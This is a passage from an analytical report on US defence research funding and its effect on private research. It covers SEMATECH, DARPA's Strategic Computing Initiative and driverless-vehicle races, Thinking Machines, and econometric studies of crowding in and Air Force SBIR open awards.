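Sumney went further, claiming that VHSIC led the independent chip makers to speed up too, because its targets went beyond their commercial objectives. This is hard to reconcile with the programme office's expectation that the targets lay within leading firms' existing plans. The firms may have had the same goals but planned to reach them later, in which case VHSIC brought the dates forward.

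### SEMATECH's research for its members

By the mid-1980s Japanese producers had taken much of the world chip market. The MIT Commission on Industrial Productivity judged the American industry "too fragmented" and called for consolidation, but Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) dispute that diagnosis. The Defense Department worried more narrowly that its weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. In 1987 American firms formed SEMATECH (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology), a research consortium that soon had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments.

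The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (called ARPA for part of this period), could contribute up to $100 million a year in matching funds, and paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million. SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment and methods at its plant in Austin, Texas, but did not design or sell chips. It first aimed to reduce the width of circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member firms for six to thirty months. Member firms could still do any research they liked on their own.

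Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million would therefore have paid 2 per cent, and one with $5 billion only 0.3 per cent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. They would also have had little say over the research.

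SEMATECH soon shifted from research in its own plant to grants for the companies that made chip-making equipment. It spent less than $30 million on projects with these suppliers in 1989 and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. The case for the change was that chip makers needed a strong domestic source of machines, and that no single firm would pay to improve equipment that its rivals could also buy. At first, SEMATECH made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with its help. After protests, it replaced this ban with an earlier chance for members to buy.

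LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. All three objected that it had abandoned its original purpose of developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead. The firms had all wanted a stronger American chip industry but disagreed about which research would produce one.

### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested what membership did to firms' research budgets. They collected the accounts of 71 American companies for the years 1970 to 1993. Only six of the fourteen founding members were in the data, since firms such as IBM did not count chips as their main business. Their basic equation was

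research ÷ sales = *a* × membership + *b* × (last year's research ÷ sales) + firm, year and age effects

Membership equals one in the years when a firm belonged to SEMATECH and zero otherwise. The firm effects remove lasting differences between firms, and the year effects remove changes common to the industry. The coefficient *a* then measures how far members departed from the pattern among non-members.

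Estimates of *a*, the effect of membership on research as a share of sales, ranged from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical and applied it to the $20.7 billion that members in the sample sold in 1991, which gives a reduction of roughly $300 million a year. This is an estimate of how much more members would have spent on research without SEMATECH. Members' research rose on average from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales after 1988, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent.

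Irwin and Klenow's preferred explanation is that members stopped duplicating each other's work. If fourteen equal firms each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches the total, the common fund equals 28 per cent of one firm's sales. If each dollar in the fund replaces only ten cents of a member's own research, that member can cut its projects by 2.8 per cent of sales, pay its dues, and still spend 1.8 per cent of sales less in total. On these assumptions, replacing about nine cents of each member's research per dollar would account for the whole estimated fall.

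Firms may instead have used the consortium as a reason to do less research, and learned less as a result. Spending figures cannot show which happened. Members' profits rose relative to other firms', as one would expect if they were getting the same knowledge more cheaply, but a firm that simply cut research would also look more profitable for a few years. Productivity would be a better test, but Irwin and Klenow found the productivity figures too erratic to show any effect.

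The fall in members' research spending is also less certain than the headline number suggests. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reanalysed the original data and found serious reporting errors. One published estimate of −1.04 points should have been −0.01. An estimate that gave large firms more weight still showed a fall of 1.5 points, so any saving may have occurred mainly at the largest members. Only 38 of the 71 companies manufactured integrated circuits, and some had nothing to do with semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added more firms and five more years of data, but their estimates remained imprecise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

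They also showed that sharing research need not reduce the total spent on it. Suppose two firms each need $60 million of preliminary research before spending $50 million on a product that will bring in $100 million. Neither would start alone, because it would spend $110 million to earn $100 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million in all and makes a profit, and their combined research spending rises from nothing to $160 million.

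The fall in members' research spending bears on whether the subsidy was justified. Irwin and Klenow argued that firms already have an incentive to share research without public money, and that a subsidy makes sense only if it commits them to research whose benefits leak to others. If that had been SEMATECH's main effect, members' spending should have risen. In a shorter article, *Sematech* (1996), Irwin and Klenow accepted that such leakage is significant in chip production and might justify government support. Flamm and Wang argued that a fall in spending cannot show whether the subsidy was worthwhile, because the benefit to society can exceed the benefit to firms even without leakage.

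### The recovery, and what the Department got

American chip makers regained market share after SEMATECH began, and one member called the consortium "a key ingredient" in the industry's resurgence. Intel believed that better yields and production methods had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for about $17 million a year. But the dollar also fell sharply in these years, a trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery. SEMATECH could have played only a minor part in the recovery even if it was well worth its members' money.

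SEMATECH's members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, at levels above their earlier contributions, and later admitted foreign firms. This is the best evidence that they valued the consortium, since companies do not usually keep paying for a project that only a subsidy made attractive. It also suggests that by 1996 the Department of Defense was paying for research that the members would have funded themselves.

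The Department of Defense paid half of SEMATECH's budget and got what it had asked for, a share in the effort to keep advanced chip-making in the United States. It did not get chips that survived radiation or worked at −55°C, because SEMATECH's members had little commercial use for them. The Department still had to buy those from specialised suppliers such as Honeywell, and then pay again to get the chips into its weapons.

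## DARPA's artificial intelligence programmes, 1983–2007

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) let SEMATECH's member firms choose most of the research there, but in artificial intelligence it wanted to choose for itself. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion trying to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Between 2004 and 2007 it held three races for driverless vehicles. Across these programmes it tried research contracts and grants, purchases of a young company's computers, and cash prizes.

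### How programme managers choose

DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays universities and firms to do research. Its programme managers, specialists who usually stay for only a few years, pick most of the projects. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how managers in the agency's computing office did this in the 1960s and 1970s. A manager telephoned a researcher whose work he knew and asked whether a certain problem interested him. If they agreed, the manager had in effect approved the proposal before it arrived. This was quick, but it depended on the manager knowing who could do the work, and it favoured people he already knew.

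In 1984 Congress required agencies to hold open competitions. DARPA managers had to advertise for proposals and limit their contact with possible contractors. One manager, Paul Losleben, said that he had twice his old budget but accomplished less, because he could no longer work out the direction of a project with the researchers. At first the advertisements did not bring in many newcomers. A call for new computer designs drew 92 proposals, and the manager, Stephen Squires, found one promising new project among them. His other five contracts that year went to work DARPA already knew. A call on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, drew 72 proposals, but none of them received the one contract signed that year.

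Squires funded projects in stages. A new idea could easily win a small budget, but it had to work at one scale before he would pay for a larger version. He also tried to limit each project to one untested technology, so that engineers could find the cause when something failed. He drew that rule from ILLIAC IV, an earlier DARPA computer in which nearly every component was new. Its cost rose from $8 million to $31 million, the builders completed only a quarter of it, and it ran at about a twentieth of the planned speed. It was still the fastest machine in the world for some problems, and Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, thought the project had gone well. Gilliam notes in an essay on DARPA's parallel computers that some people consider it a success and others an abject failure.

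### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In the early 1980s Kahn wanted a large increase in funding for chips, computer design and artificial intelligence, and he expected military uses to follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products. The plan of October 1983 reflected both views, describing a broad base of technology but also promising three military applications on a fixed timetable. Cooper did not think that Japan's rival computer programme was a serious threat, but he found it useful in arguing for funding.

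DARPA aimed each application at one military service, according to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

| Application | Service | What the plan promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | A vehicle that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it, but work on Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab research vehicles continued |
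| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | A computer assistant for navigation, tactics and mission planning | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful components |
| Battle Management | Navy | Software to assess enemy forces, propose strikes and simulate the results | The Navy got two working systems for planning and analysis |

The plan required engineers to design the land vehicle around computers and software that other contractors had not yet invented. The vehicle needed an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed 50 to 100. Its vision system needed at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what contemporary machines achieved. Together, the systems had to fit within 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

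Researchers could not produce some of those inventions, including a method for reliably turning camera data into a coherent picture of the ground ahead and a general-purpose expert system that a contractor could adapt to any task. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their targets. Planning software also did well, which is why the Navy's application succeeded. DART, a logistics program that DARPA added later, is said to have saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative spent on artificial intelligence. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without providing a calculation, so it deserves some caution.

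DARPA changed course several times. Cooper and Kahn left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, whom they had hired to run the initiative. Budget cuts soon followed. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought it absurd to plan the advance of a whole field. He moved money from expert systems to whatever was progressing, chiefly parallel computers, which use many processors at once. By the early 1990s the goal was a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second, mostly on scientific problems. The initiative ended without announcement in June 1993, having cost $1,000,417,775.68.

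DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later withdrew its funding, and they never got all the records they asked for. They strongly criticise the plan, arguing that nobody can schedule inventions that must fit together before any of them exists, but they think the money probably did as much good as in any government research programme. DARPA could decide who worked on a problem but had little control over whether it was solved. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* suggests that the time was not ripe for many of the goals. That seems right for computer vision, which better management would probably not have rescued in the 1980s.

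### Thinking Machines and its best customer

Squires found only one new project among the 92 proposals, from a start-up called Thinking Machines. Its co-founder Danny Hillis had designed a computer called the Connection Machine during his doctoral research at MIT. Most computers then had one processor, which carried out one operation at a time. The Connection Machine had about 65,000 very simple processors, all applying the same instruction to different pieces of data. For example, it could search thousands of documents for a phrase simultaneously.

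The company finished a quarter-size prototype in May 1985, six weeks early, and DARPA immediately took up its option on the full version. Connection Machines were on sale by the following spring. The company had sold a dozen by the summer of 1987, about half of them to DARPA, which passed them on to researchers working on its other projects. DARPA also agreed to spend $3.8 million over two years on better software, training for users and a storage system.

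DARPA's purchases of Thinking Machines computers did much of what the Minuteman orders had done for chips. They paid for early machines that few private customers wanted and created a group of people who knew how to use them. Chip makers had found civilian buyers within a few years, but Thinking Machines never found many. By 1994 DARPA had bought at least 24 of its computers, while commercial customers had bought about a tenth of the total. Roland and Shiman give that total as 150 in one place and 125 in another, but on either figure DARPA bought more than all the commercial customers together.

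Hillis had designed Thinking Machines' first Connection Machine for artificial intelligence, but that market barely existed. *Final Report*, an MIT course paper on the company, attributes its move towards scientific computing to customers' demands and growing competition. DARPA's priorities were shifting in the same direction. According to Inc.'s *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), the company did not need to make good business decisions in its first few years because it had DARPA's backing. Roland and Shiman report that it spent $120 million in capital over eleven years and made less than $2 million in profit.

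DARPA's support eventually became a political problem. Thinking Machines and Intel held about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers, and in 1993 critics attributed their position to favouritism by DARPA. GAO found that DARPA had not taken part in any major purchase of new machines from their rivals. Squires lost his post that August. Thinking Machines' revenue had peaked at $92 million in 1992. The company lost $20 million in 1993, filed for bankruptcy in August 1994 and survived only as a software business.

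The company clearly depended on government buyers, but it is harder to show that DARPA steered its research, because Hillis wanted to build a massively parallel computer before DARPA paid him to. The agency's money let him build it at full size and then let the company put off looking for other customers. This dependence was not the only cause of the bankruptcy. The founders had little business experience and spent lavishly, the supercomputer market was weakening, and Intel and Cray Research were selling competing machines. A company with more commercial customers might still have survived these problems.

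### The driverless-vehicle races

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and had given DARPA the power to award prizes. A prize allowed DARPA to describe a task and pay only if somebody completed it, instead of choosing a contractor in advance and paying for the attempt.

| Race | Course | First prize | Starters | Finishers | Winner |
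|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | 15 | 0 | None |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | 23 | 5 | Stanford University |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets | $2 million | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon University |

No vehicle finished DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about seven miles. "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course," DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said in Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), explaining that the aim was to spark interest. Tether had a motive to say this after that result, but interest did grow. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that applications rose from 106 to 195 for the second race, and that 160 of those teams were new.

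In the second race, nineteen months after the first, 22 of the 23 starters got further than seven miles. The route was different, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain. Stanford's car, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Its lasers, camera and radar scanned the ground ahead, and its software combined their readings into a map of where it could drive, then chose a direction and a speed. The software ran on six ordinary commercial processors in the boot. Stanley went four times as far as the 1983 plan required of the Army's vehicle, but it averaged only 31 km/h and followed a route that DARPA supplied, whereas the Army's vehicle was supposed to plan its own.

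The second race cost DARPA $9.8 million including the prize, or about 1 per cent of what Strategic Computing had cost. Teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract, so they needed other funding. Stanford's main sponsors were a Volkswagen research laboratory, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, Android and Red Bull. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 teams that reached the semi-final, many of them in their own time. Divided among them all, the prize would have come to less than $2,000 each. If each person had given 200 hours worth $50 an hour, to use invented figures, their time alone would have been worth over $10 million, more than DARPA spent on the whole event.

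The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic, and vehicles had to obey the rules of the road among other moving cars on a closed military base. Two years later Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless-car project, which later became Waymo. He recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. A team from Morgan Hill, California, had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers for the 2005 race. Their company, Velodyne, later sold it to other teams and to Google.

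Senior people and a piece of hardware moved from a military competition into a large commercial project, which is strong evidence that the races changed the direction of private research. R&D World traces today's robotaxis partly to the goal that Congress set. Some private work would have happened anyway. Robotic lawn mowers and farm tractors were already in production in 2004, and the Stanford team hoped from the start to make ordinary driving safer, a goal that car makers shared. The races probably brought the right people together several years sooner and showed a company like Google whom to hire.

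The armed forces gained less from the races. Oshkosh, whose truck finished the 2005 race, adapted its technology for an Army supply vehicle within months, and TORC Robotics, a finisher in 2007, later developed vehicles for the Marine Corps. But a year before the 2015 deadline for unmanned combat vehicles, DARPA (2014) was still describing military development work. It listed the information technology and car industries first among those advancing the technology.

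### What lasted after the money stopped

The research contracts had the most uneven results. Carnegie Mellon used DARPA's money to develop a parallel computer called Warp. General Electric produced a commercial version, and Intel worked with the university to put each of Warp's processing units on a single chip. IBM refused to make copies of its experimental machine for other researchers, so DARPA stopped paying, and IBM carried on alone. Bolt, Beranek and Newman redesigned its machine to suit scientific customers, overran its budget and patented some of the results. DARPA ordered no more copies, but the firm used part of the technology in a commercial computer. In all three cases, companies continued the work after DARPA's support ended because they had their own reasons to do so. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two artificial intelligence software companies that DARPA had backed, found no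 larger market and went back to their earlier niches.

DARPA's computer purchases had a faster and more complete effect because they supported a whole company, Thinking Machines, and its only product line. They also left that company most vulnerable to a loss of DARPA funding. When a contract ended at IBM, a research team needed a new budget, whereas Thinking Machines needed new customers for nearly everything it made.

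The races cost DARPA the least and led to the largest private effort, but they drew on earlier research funding. Carnegie Mellon, which took second and third place in 2005, had worked on driverless vehicles under Strategic Computing two decades earlier. A prize can attract people who already have the skills or can acquire them in a year or two, but it would have been a poor way to fund the many years of work on computer vision that came first.

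The three methods also served very different markets. Nearly everyone travels by road, so a company that developed driverless cars could hope for enormous sales. Far fewer customers needed a computer with 65,000 processors. This difference may explain more of the contrast between Google's project and Thinking Machines than the choice between a prize and a purchase does. If DARPA had offered a $2 million prize for a chip that could survive radiation, it would probably have attracted Honeywell and a few other defence contractors, but not sponsors such as Red Bull.

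## Statistical evidence on defence money and private research

The histories of Texas Instruments, Honeywell and Thinking Machines don't show what each company would have researched without military money. Economists try to find out by comparing many firms or industries that received different amounts of it. They have fairly good evidence on the rate of private research but less on its direction, mainly because company accounts record how much a firm spends on research and rarely what the research is about.

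These comparisons are all hard to interpret because governments do not award contracts at random. A firm with a promising radar design will probably spend more of its own money on radar research and also win more radar contracts. Its own research spending and its contracts would then rise together even if the contracts had no effect on that spending.

### Research aimed at winning contracts

Lichtenberg (1986), in *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, argued that a good deal of the research firms pay for themselves is military. The government uses major weapons contracts as prizes to encourage companies to do defence research at their own expense. It encourages this research before awarding a contract because the results help officials see who could do the work.

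Suppose four equally strong firms compete for a contract that will earn the winner $200 million. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $50 million on average, so it could justify spending up to that much on research. Together they might spend $200 million, three-quarters of it at firms that lose. If officials had already chosen a supplier, none of the four would have this reason to spend. By this argument, private research depends on whether the government buys competitively as well as on how much it buys.

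Lichtenberg compared companies' research spending over time with their federal contracts. He concluded that about 30 per cent of private industrial research in the United States in 1984 was related to government procurement, mostly for defence, and that rising federal demand accounted for almost half of the growth in private research between 1979 and 1984. The *American Economic Review* published a later version of the study in 1988. Following the same firms over time controls for lasting differences between them, but it cannot control for a new technical opportunity that brings a firm more contracts and more research in the same year. The estimate also comes from a military build-up, when the contracts to be won were unusually large.

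If Lichtenberg was even roughly right, crowding in does not necessarily mean more civilian research. A firm that adds $10 million to its research budget and spends it all on a fighter proposal has increased its private research but not its civilian research. Firms also recover some of the private money through reimbursement for independent research and development. In another study, using contractor-level data from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, Lichtenberg calculated that this reimbursement gave contractors a much larger long-run subsidy than the 1981 federal research tax credit.

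### Defence budgets as an instrument

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) uses an instrumental variable to address the problem that contracts are not awarded at random. The instrument must change how much public research money an industry receives for reasons unrelated to the industry's own research prospects, and it must affect private research only through that money. Changes in defence research spending are a plausible candidate, since governments usually raise military budgets because of wars and rivalries rather than the research prospects of particular industries.

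Moretti and colleagues used predicted rather than actual defence research spending, because officials may still direct actual spending to the industries that are advancing fastest. Economists usually make such predictions by dividing the national total among industries according to fixed historical shares. If a country adds $1 billion to its defence research budget after a border conflict, and aerospace has historically received 40 per cent and chemicals 2 per cent, the prediction is an extra $400 million for aerospace and $20 million for chemicals, whatever officials decided that year. Economists then test whether private research grew more in aerospace than in chemicals.

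In simplified form, the relationship they estimate is

log(private research) = *β* × log(earlier government-funded research) + other factors

where *β* is an elasticity, the percentage change in private research for each 1 per cent change in government-funded research. Using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. That is crowding in, and it is better evidence than a simple comparison of firms with and without contracts. The additional private research also raised productivity, and private research rose in the same industry in other countries.

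The estimate is valid only if defence budgets affect private research through research funding alone. A military build-up usually brings product orders too, and the chip makers of the 1960s responded far more to orders than to research contracts. If orders and research money rise together in the same industries, some of the 5 to 6 per cent may be due to the orders. The estimate also describes industries that defence research reaches, so it is weak evidence about industries that have never received much of this money. It does not directly measure which subjects the additional research covered.

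### The elasticity in dollars

An elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6 may look as if each public dollar brings in 50 or 60 cents of private research. That is not what it means, because the two percentages apply to different amounts of money. The conversion is

extra private dollars per public dollar = *β* × (private research ÷ government-funded research)

Two industries with the same total research budget show how much this matters. The amounts are invented.

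| | Mostly private industry | Mostly public industry |
|---|---|---|
| Government-funded research | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Privately funded research | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% more government money | $200 million | $800 million |
| 5–6% more private research | $400–480 million | $100–120 million |
| Extra private research per public dollar | $2.00–2.40 | $0.13–0.15 |

The elasticity is the same in both columns, but a public dollar appears to bring in sixteen times as much private research in the first industry as in the second. Congress could learn very little about value for money from the elasticity without the two budgets.

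The conversion also becomes implausible when private research is very large compared with public funding. An AI company might spend $10 billion a year of its own money on research and receive $2 million from the government, about what the Defense Department committed to OpenAI on signing their 2025 agreement. Applied mechanically, the elasticity implies that a 10 per cent increase in the government money, or $200,000, would lead the company to spend an additional $500 million to $600 million on research. The estimate is an average for industries and firms where public money was a meaningful part of the total, and it should not be applied to a company where the public share is one part in five thousand.

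### Higher pay instead of more research

Spending more on research does not necessarily produce more of it. Training a physicist takes years, so the number of physicists barely changes for some time after a budget increase. If an industry employs 10,000 researchers at $100,000 each and its research budget rises by 10 per cent, but it cannot find more researchers to hire, employers bid against each other and pay rises to $110,000. Recorded research spending then increases by $100 million, although the same people are doing the same amount of work.

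Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and found that government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on federal research spending, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these rises. This difference makes it less likely that pay was rising across all fields of engineering.

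Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If the same correction applied to the mostly private industry above, the $400 million of extra spending would buy only as much research as roughly $270 million to $310 million would have bought at the old wages. The correction should shrink over time if better pay draws more students into the field, but a defence build-up may be over before they graduate.

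Higher pay also affects firms that have no government contracts. A computer manufacturer has to match what defence contractors pay electrical engineers, so its research costs more and it can afford less of it. This kind of crowding out does not appear in the contractors' own accounts. Comparing contractors with other firms may even make it look like crowding in, since a fall in research at the other firms makes the contractors' research look stronger by comparison.

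If the number of engineers is fixed and the defence industry employs more of them, other industries must employ fewer. This also changes the direction of private research, although Goolsbee measured wages, not research subjects. A firm that never dealt with the military may have to drop a civilian project even if the firms with contracts change none of theirs.

### The promise of production orders

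Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, explain crowding in much as Lichtenberg did. They matched $4.2 trillion of federal procurement contracts, from all agencies, to publicly traded American companies. Companies that received government research contracts invested more in their own scientific research. They were attracted by an implicit promise of later sales, because firms that showed strong technical ability could win production contracts without competing again.

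This is consistent with the idea that competition stimulates private research. Firms have a reason to spend their own money while the government is still choosing among them, and winning is worth more if the winner does not have to compete for the production work. A contract that an incumbent is certain to get provides neither incentive.

In an earlier version of the study, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca reported that crowding in had weakened over time as the government increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. In their theoretical model, combining the two can produce better research at a lower total cost to the government if the firms doing the research can also manufacture the result. A laboratory that cannot manufacture gains much less from a promise of production orders. Other transaction agreements that allow follow-on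 production restore some of the link between research and production contracts.

The results apply to companies large enough to be publicly traded, which makes them more relevant to big technology firms than most research on defence contracts. They concern how much science companies do, and perhaps some shift from development towards science. They do not show that companies moved their science to new subjects. A company might do more research on materials it had always studied because the government made that research more profitable.

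### Air Force awards with and without a set topic

The best-designed test of how a contract's terms affect research comes from the Air Force's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) awards. For decades the Air Force asked small firms for specific technologies, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open topics, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The same kind of panel judged both types of proposals by the same criteria.

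*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. One of the four authors worked for the Air Force, which supplied the scores of losing firms, data that researchers rarely see. The full data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. The main analysis uses 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

Three officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals within each topic and made awards down the list until the money ran out. If a topic had money for ten awards, the tenth firm won and the eleventh did not, although evaluators had rated them almost equally. A large difference in how such firms fare later is therefore probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity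 design. It avoids a weakness of Irwin and Klenow's study of SEMATECH, whose members had chosen to join.

The design fails if officials can push a favoured firm over the cut-off. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above it, and winners and losers near it had similar histories. Evaluators also disagreed a good deal. For 81 per cent of applicants, at least one part of the score was more typical of firms on the other side of the cut-off. An official who wanted to lift a particular firm above it could not rely on the others to agree.

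In simplified form, their equation is

later outcome = *β*₁ × award + *β*₂ × award × open topic + adjustments for rank, score and topic

Here *β*₁ is the effect of winning a specified-topic award, and *β*₁ + *β*₂ is the effect of winning an open award. For a firm's chance of getting a later defence contract outside the SBIR programme, *β*₁ was −8.6 percentage points and *β*₂ was 20.0, so an open award raised that chance by 11.4 points. The other effects in the table are calculated the same way, and each outcome is measured up to January 2023.

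| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of specified award (points) | Effect of open award (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of high originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Open awards did better than specified awards although they were much smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. Firms that won specified awards were no more likely than losers to get venture funding or an ordinary defence contract. They had fewer patents and more further SBIR awards, but both effects were only weakly significant, and no other effect of specified awards could be distinguished from chance.

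The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes of the effects. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point difference in later contracts runs from about 1 point to 39. The estimated effect of an open award on venture capital has also changed between versions, from 5.4 points in an earlier Cato Institute brief to 11.8 points later. The accepted paper and a summary, Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, both describe the newer effect as 178 per cent of the average, but 11.8 points on an average of 9.2 is 128 per cent. The difference between open and specified awards remained when Howell and colleagues looked only at the two firms on either side of each cut-off, and when they used all the proposals since 2003.

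### Were the open applicants simply better firms?

Nearly 10 per cent of applicants to the open topics already had venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent for specified topics, and more of them came from places such as Silicon Valley. An open programme might therefore succeed because it reached these firms rather than because it let them choose the subject.

In one of several tests, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied for specified topics before 2018 and later applied for open ones. Winning an open award raised these firms' chance of a later defence contract by 16.4 percentage points, which suggests that open awards also worked for companies used to the old system. The effect on their venture funding was smaller and uncertain.

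They also compared the specified topics with one another. They used software to measure how much the wording of proposals varied within each topic, since proposals differed more when a topic left room for interpretation. In the more tightly specified topics, winning an award reduced the chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points. In the loosest third, the effect was 7.4 percentage points higher, which made it slightly positive. This is probably the most convincing of the tests, because it compares awards within one programme that attracted similar firms.

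SBTC (2022), a council representing small technology companies, objected that an earlier version of the study did not compare the open topics with the successful traditional programme. The published study does compare them with specified topics, including awards made long before the reform. A fairer objection would be that patents and venture capital are poor measures of the value of a replacement for silver paint, which might save the Air Force money without attracting any investor. Howell and colleagues answer that the military can put a technology to use only through a later contract outside the SBIR programme, and that specified awards did not make such contracts more likely.

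### What the awards changed

The open awards probably increased the rate of research at small firms, but it is much less clear that they changed its direction. Firms could take something they were already developing for private customers and look for a military use for it. The Air Force got access to more commercial technology by giving up much of its control over what firms developed.

The later contracts do not show whether the awards redirected research, because Howell and colleagues could link them to the firm but not to the technology in its award. One of their examples, the rocket company Aevum, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The award may have helped the company find a buyer, but two months is too short for it to have redirected much research. Anduril, the best-known firm to enter defence through the open topics, was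 building military technology from the start, so its success is weak evidence about whether civilian companies change course.

Patents are closer to the research itself. A patent counts as original if it cites earlier patents from a wide range of technical fields. The score is

originality = 1 − Σ*c*ⱼ²

where *c*ⱼ is the share of its citations that go to field *j*. A patent that cites only one field scores 0, and one that divides its citations equally among four fields scores 0.75. Open awards made high-scoring patents more likely, so firms may have been combining ideas from more fields. The score would be the same if every one of those ideas had been in the business plan already.

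Winning a specified award raised a first-time applicant's chance of getting more than one further SBIR award by about three times the average. Officials worry about "SBIR mills", firms that live on research awards and sell little. A young company that learns to write proposals for the Air Force and stops trying to win civilian customers has changed direction, though not in a way that officials wanted. The fall in patenting also suggests such a change. This lock-in to SBIR awards may be the clearest change of direction in the study, but repeat awards measure it only roughly, since a firm could win several and still have a healthy commercial business.

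Open awards showed no such effect in their first years. Nearly all the open applicants in 2020 were new to the programme, while about 40 per cent of applicants for specified topics in 2019 had won an Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years. But the open topics were then only two years old, and firms may need longer to become dependent on them. The size of a programme and the breadth of its topics probably matter too. The Department of Energy runs a smaller SBIR programme with broader topics, and in 2019 about half of its winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

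Large defence contractors have had decades to adapt to a single buyer, the Defense Department. According to Microeconomic Insights, in 1976 they produced about 15 per cent more innovation than similar firms outside defence, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them. By 2019 they produced 15 per cent less, or 40 per cent less excluding the citations they gave each other. Over the same period, 225 companies merged into six. Dependence on the department may have contributed to the decline, but so may the mergers, and the comparison has no cut-off or instrument to separate the two effects.

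### Wartime research and later invention

The strongest statistical evidence that military money can change the direction of research comes from the Second World War. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected data on all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the US government's wartime research agency. Its programme was one of the largest public investments in applied research in US history.

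Places and technologies received different amounts of this money, so Gross and Sampat could trace what happened to each after the war. The funding helped create clusters of technology firms across the country, with more new high-tech companies and more jobs, and the effects lasted at least until the 1970s. Gross and Sampat stated the result on direction most plainly in the 2020 version of the study, where they concluded that wartime research had permanently shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

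The change persisted after the money stopped, as one would expect from a lasting change of direction. Gross and Sampat attribute this to self-reinforcing growth, in which researchers and companies settle near others in the same field and inventors build on earlier inventions. Temporary funding can therefore have a permanent effect if it is large enough to start this process.

Few defence contracts come close to that size. The office also operated in wartime, when many scientists were willing to drop their own projects and the armed forces needed whatever worked. The military kept buying electronics and aircraft during the Cold War, so some of the later invention may be a response to new orders rather than a result of the wartime research. The study is good evidence that a government can redirect invention by mobilising much of a country's research at once, but it does not show that a buyer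 can do so with an ordinary contract.

### Why the estimates may not fit frontier AI companies

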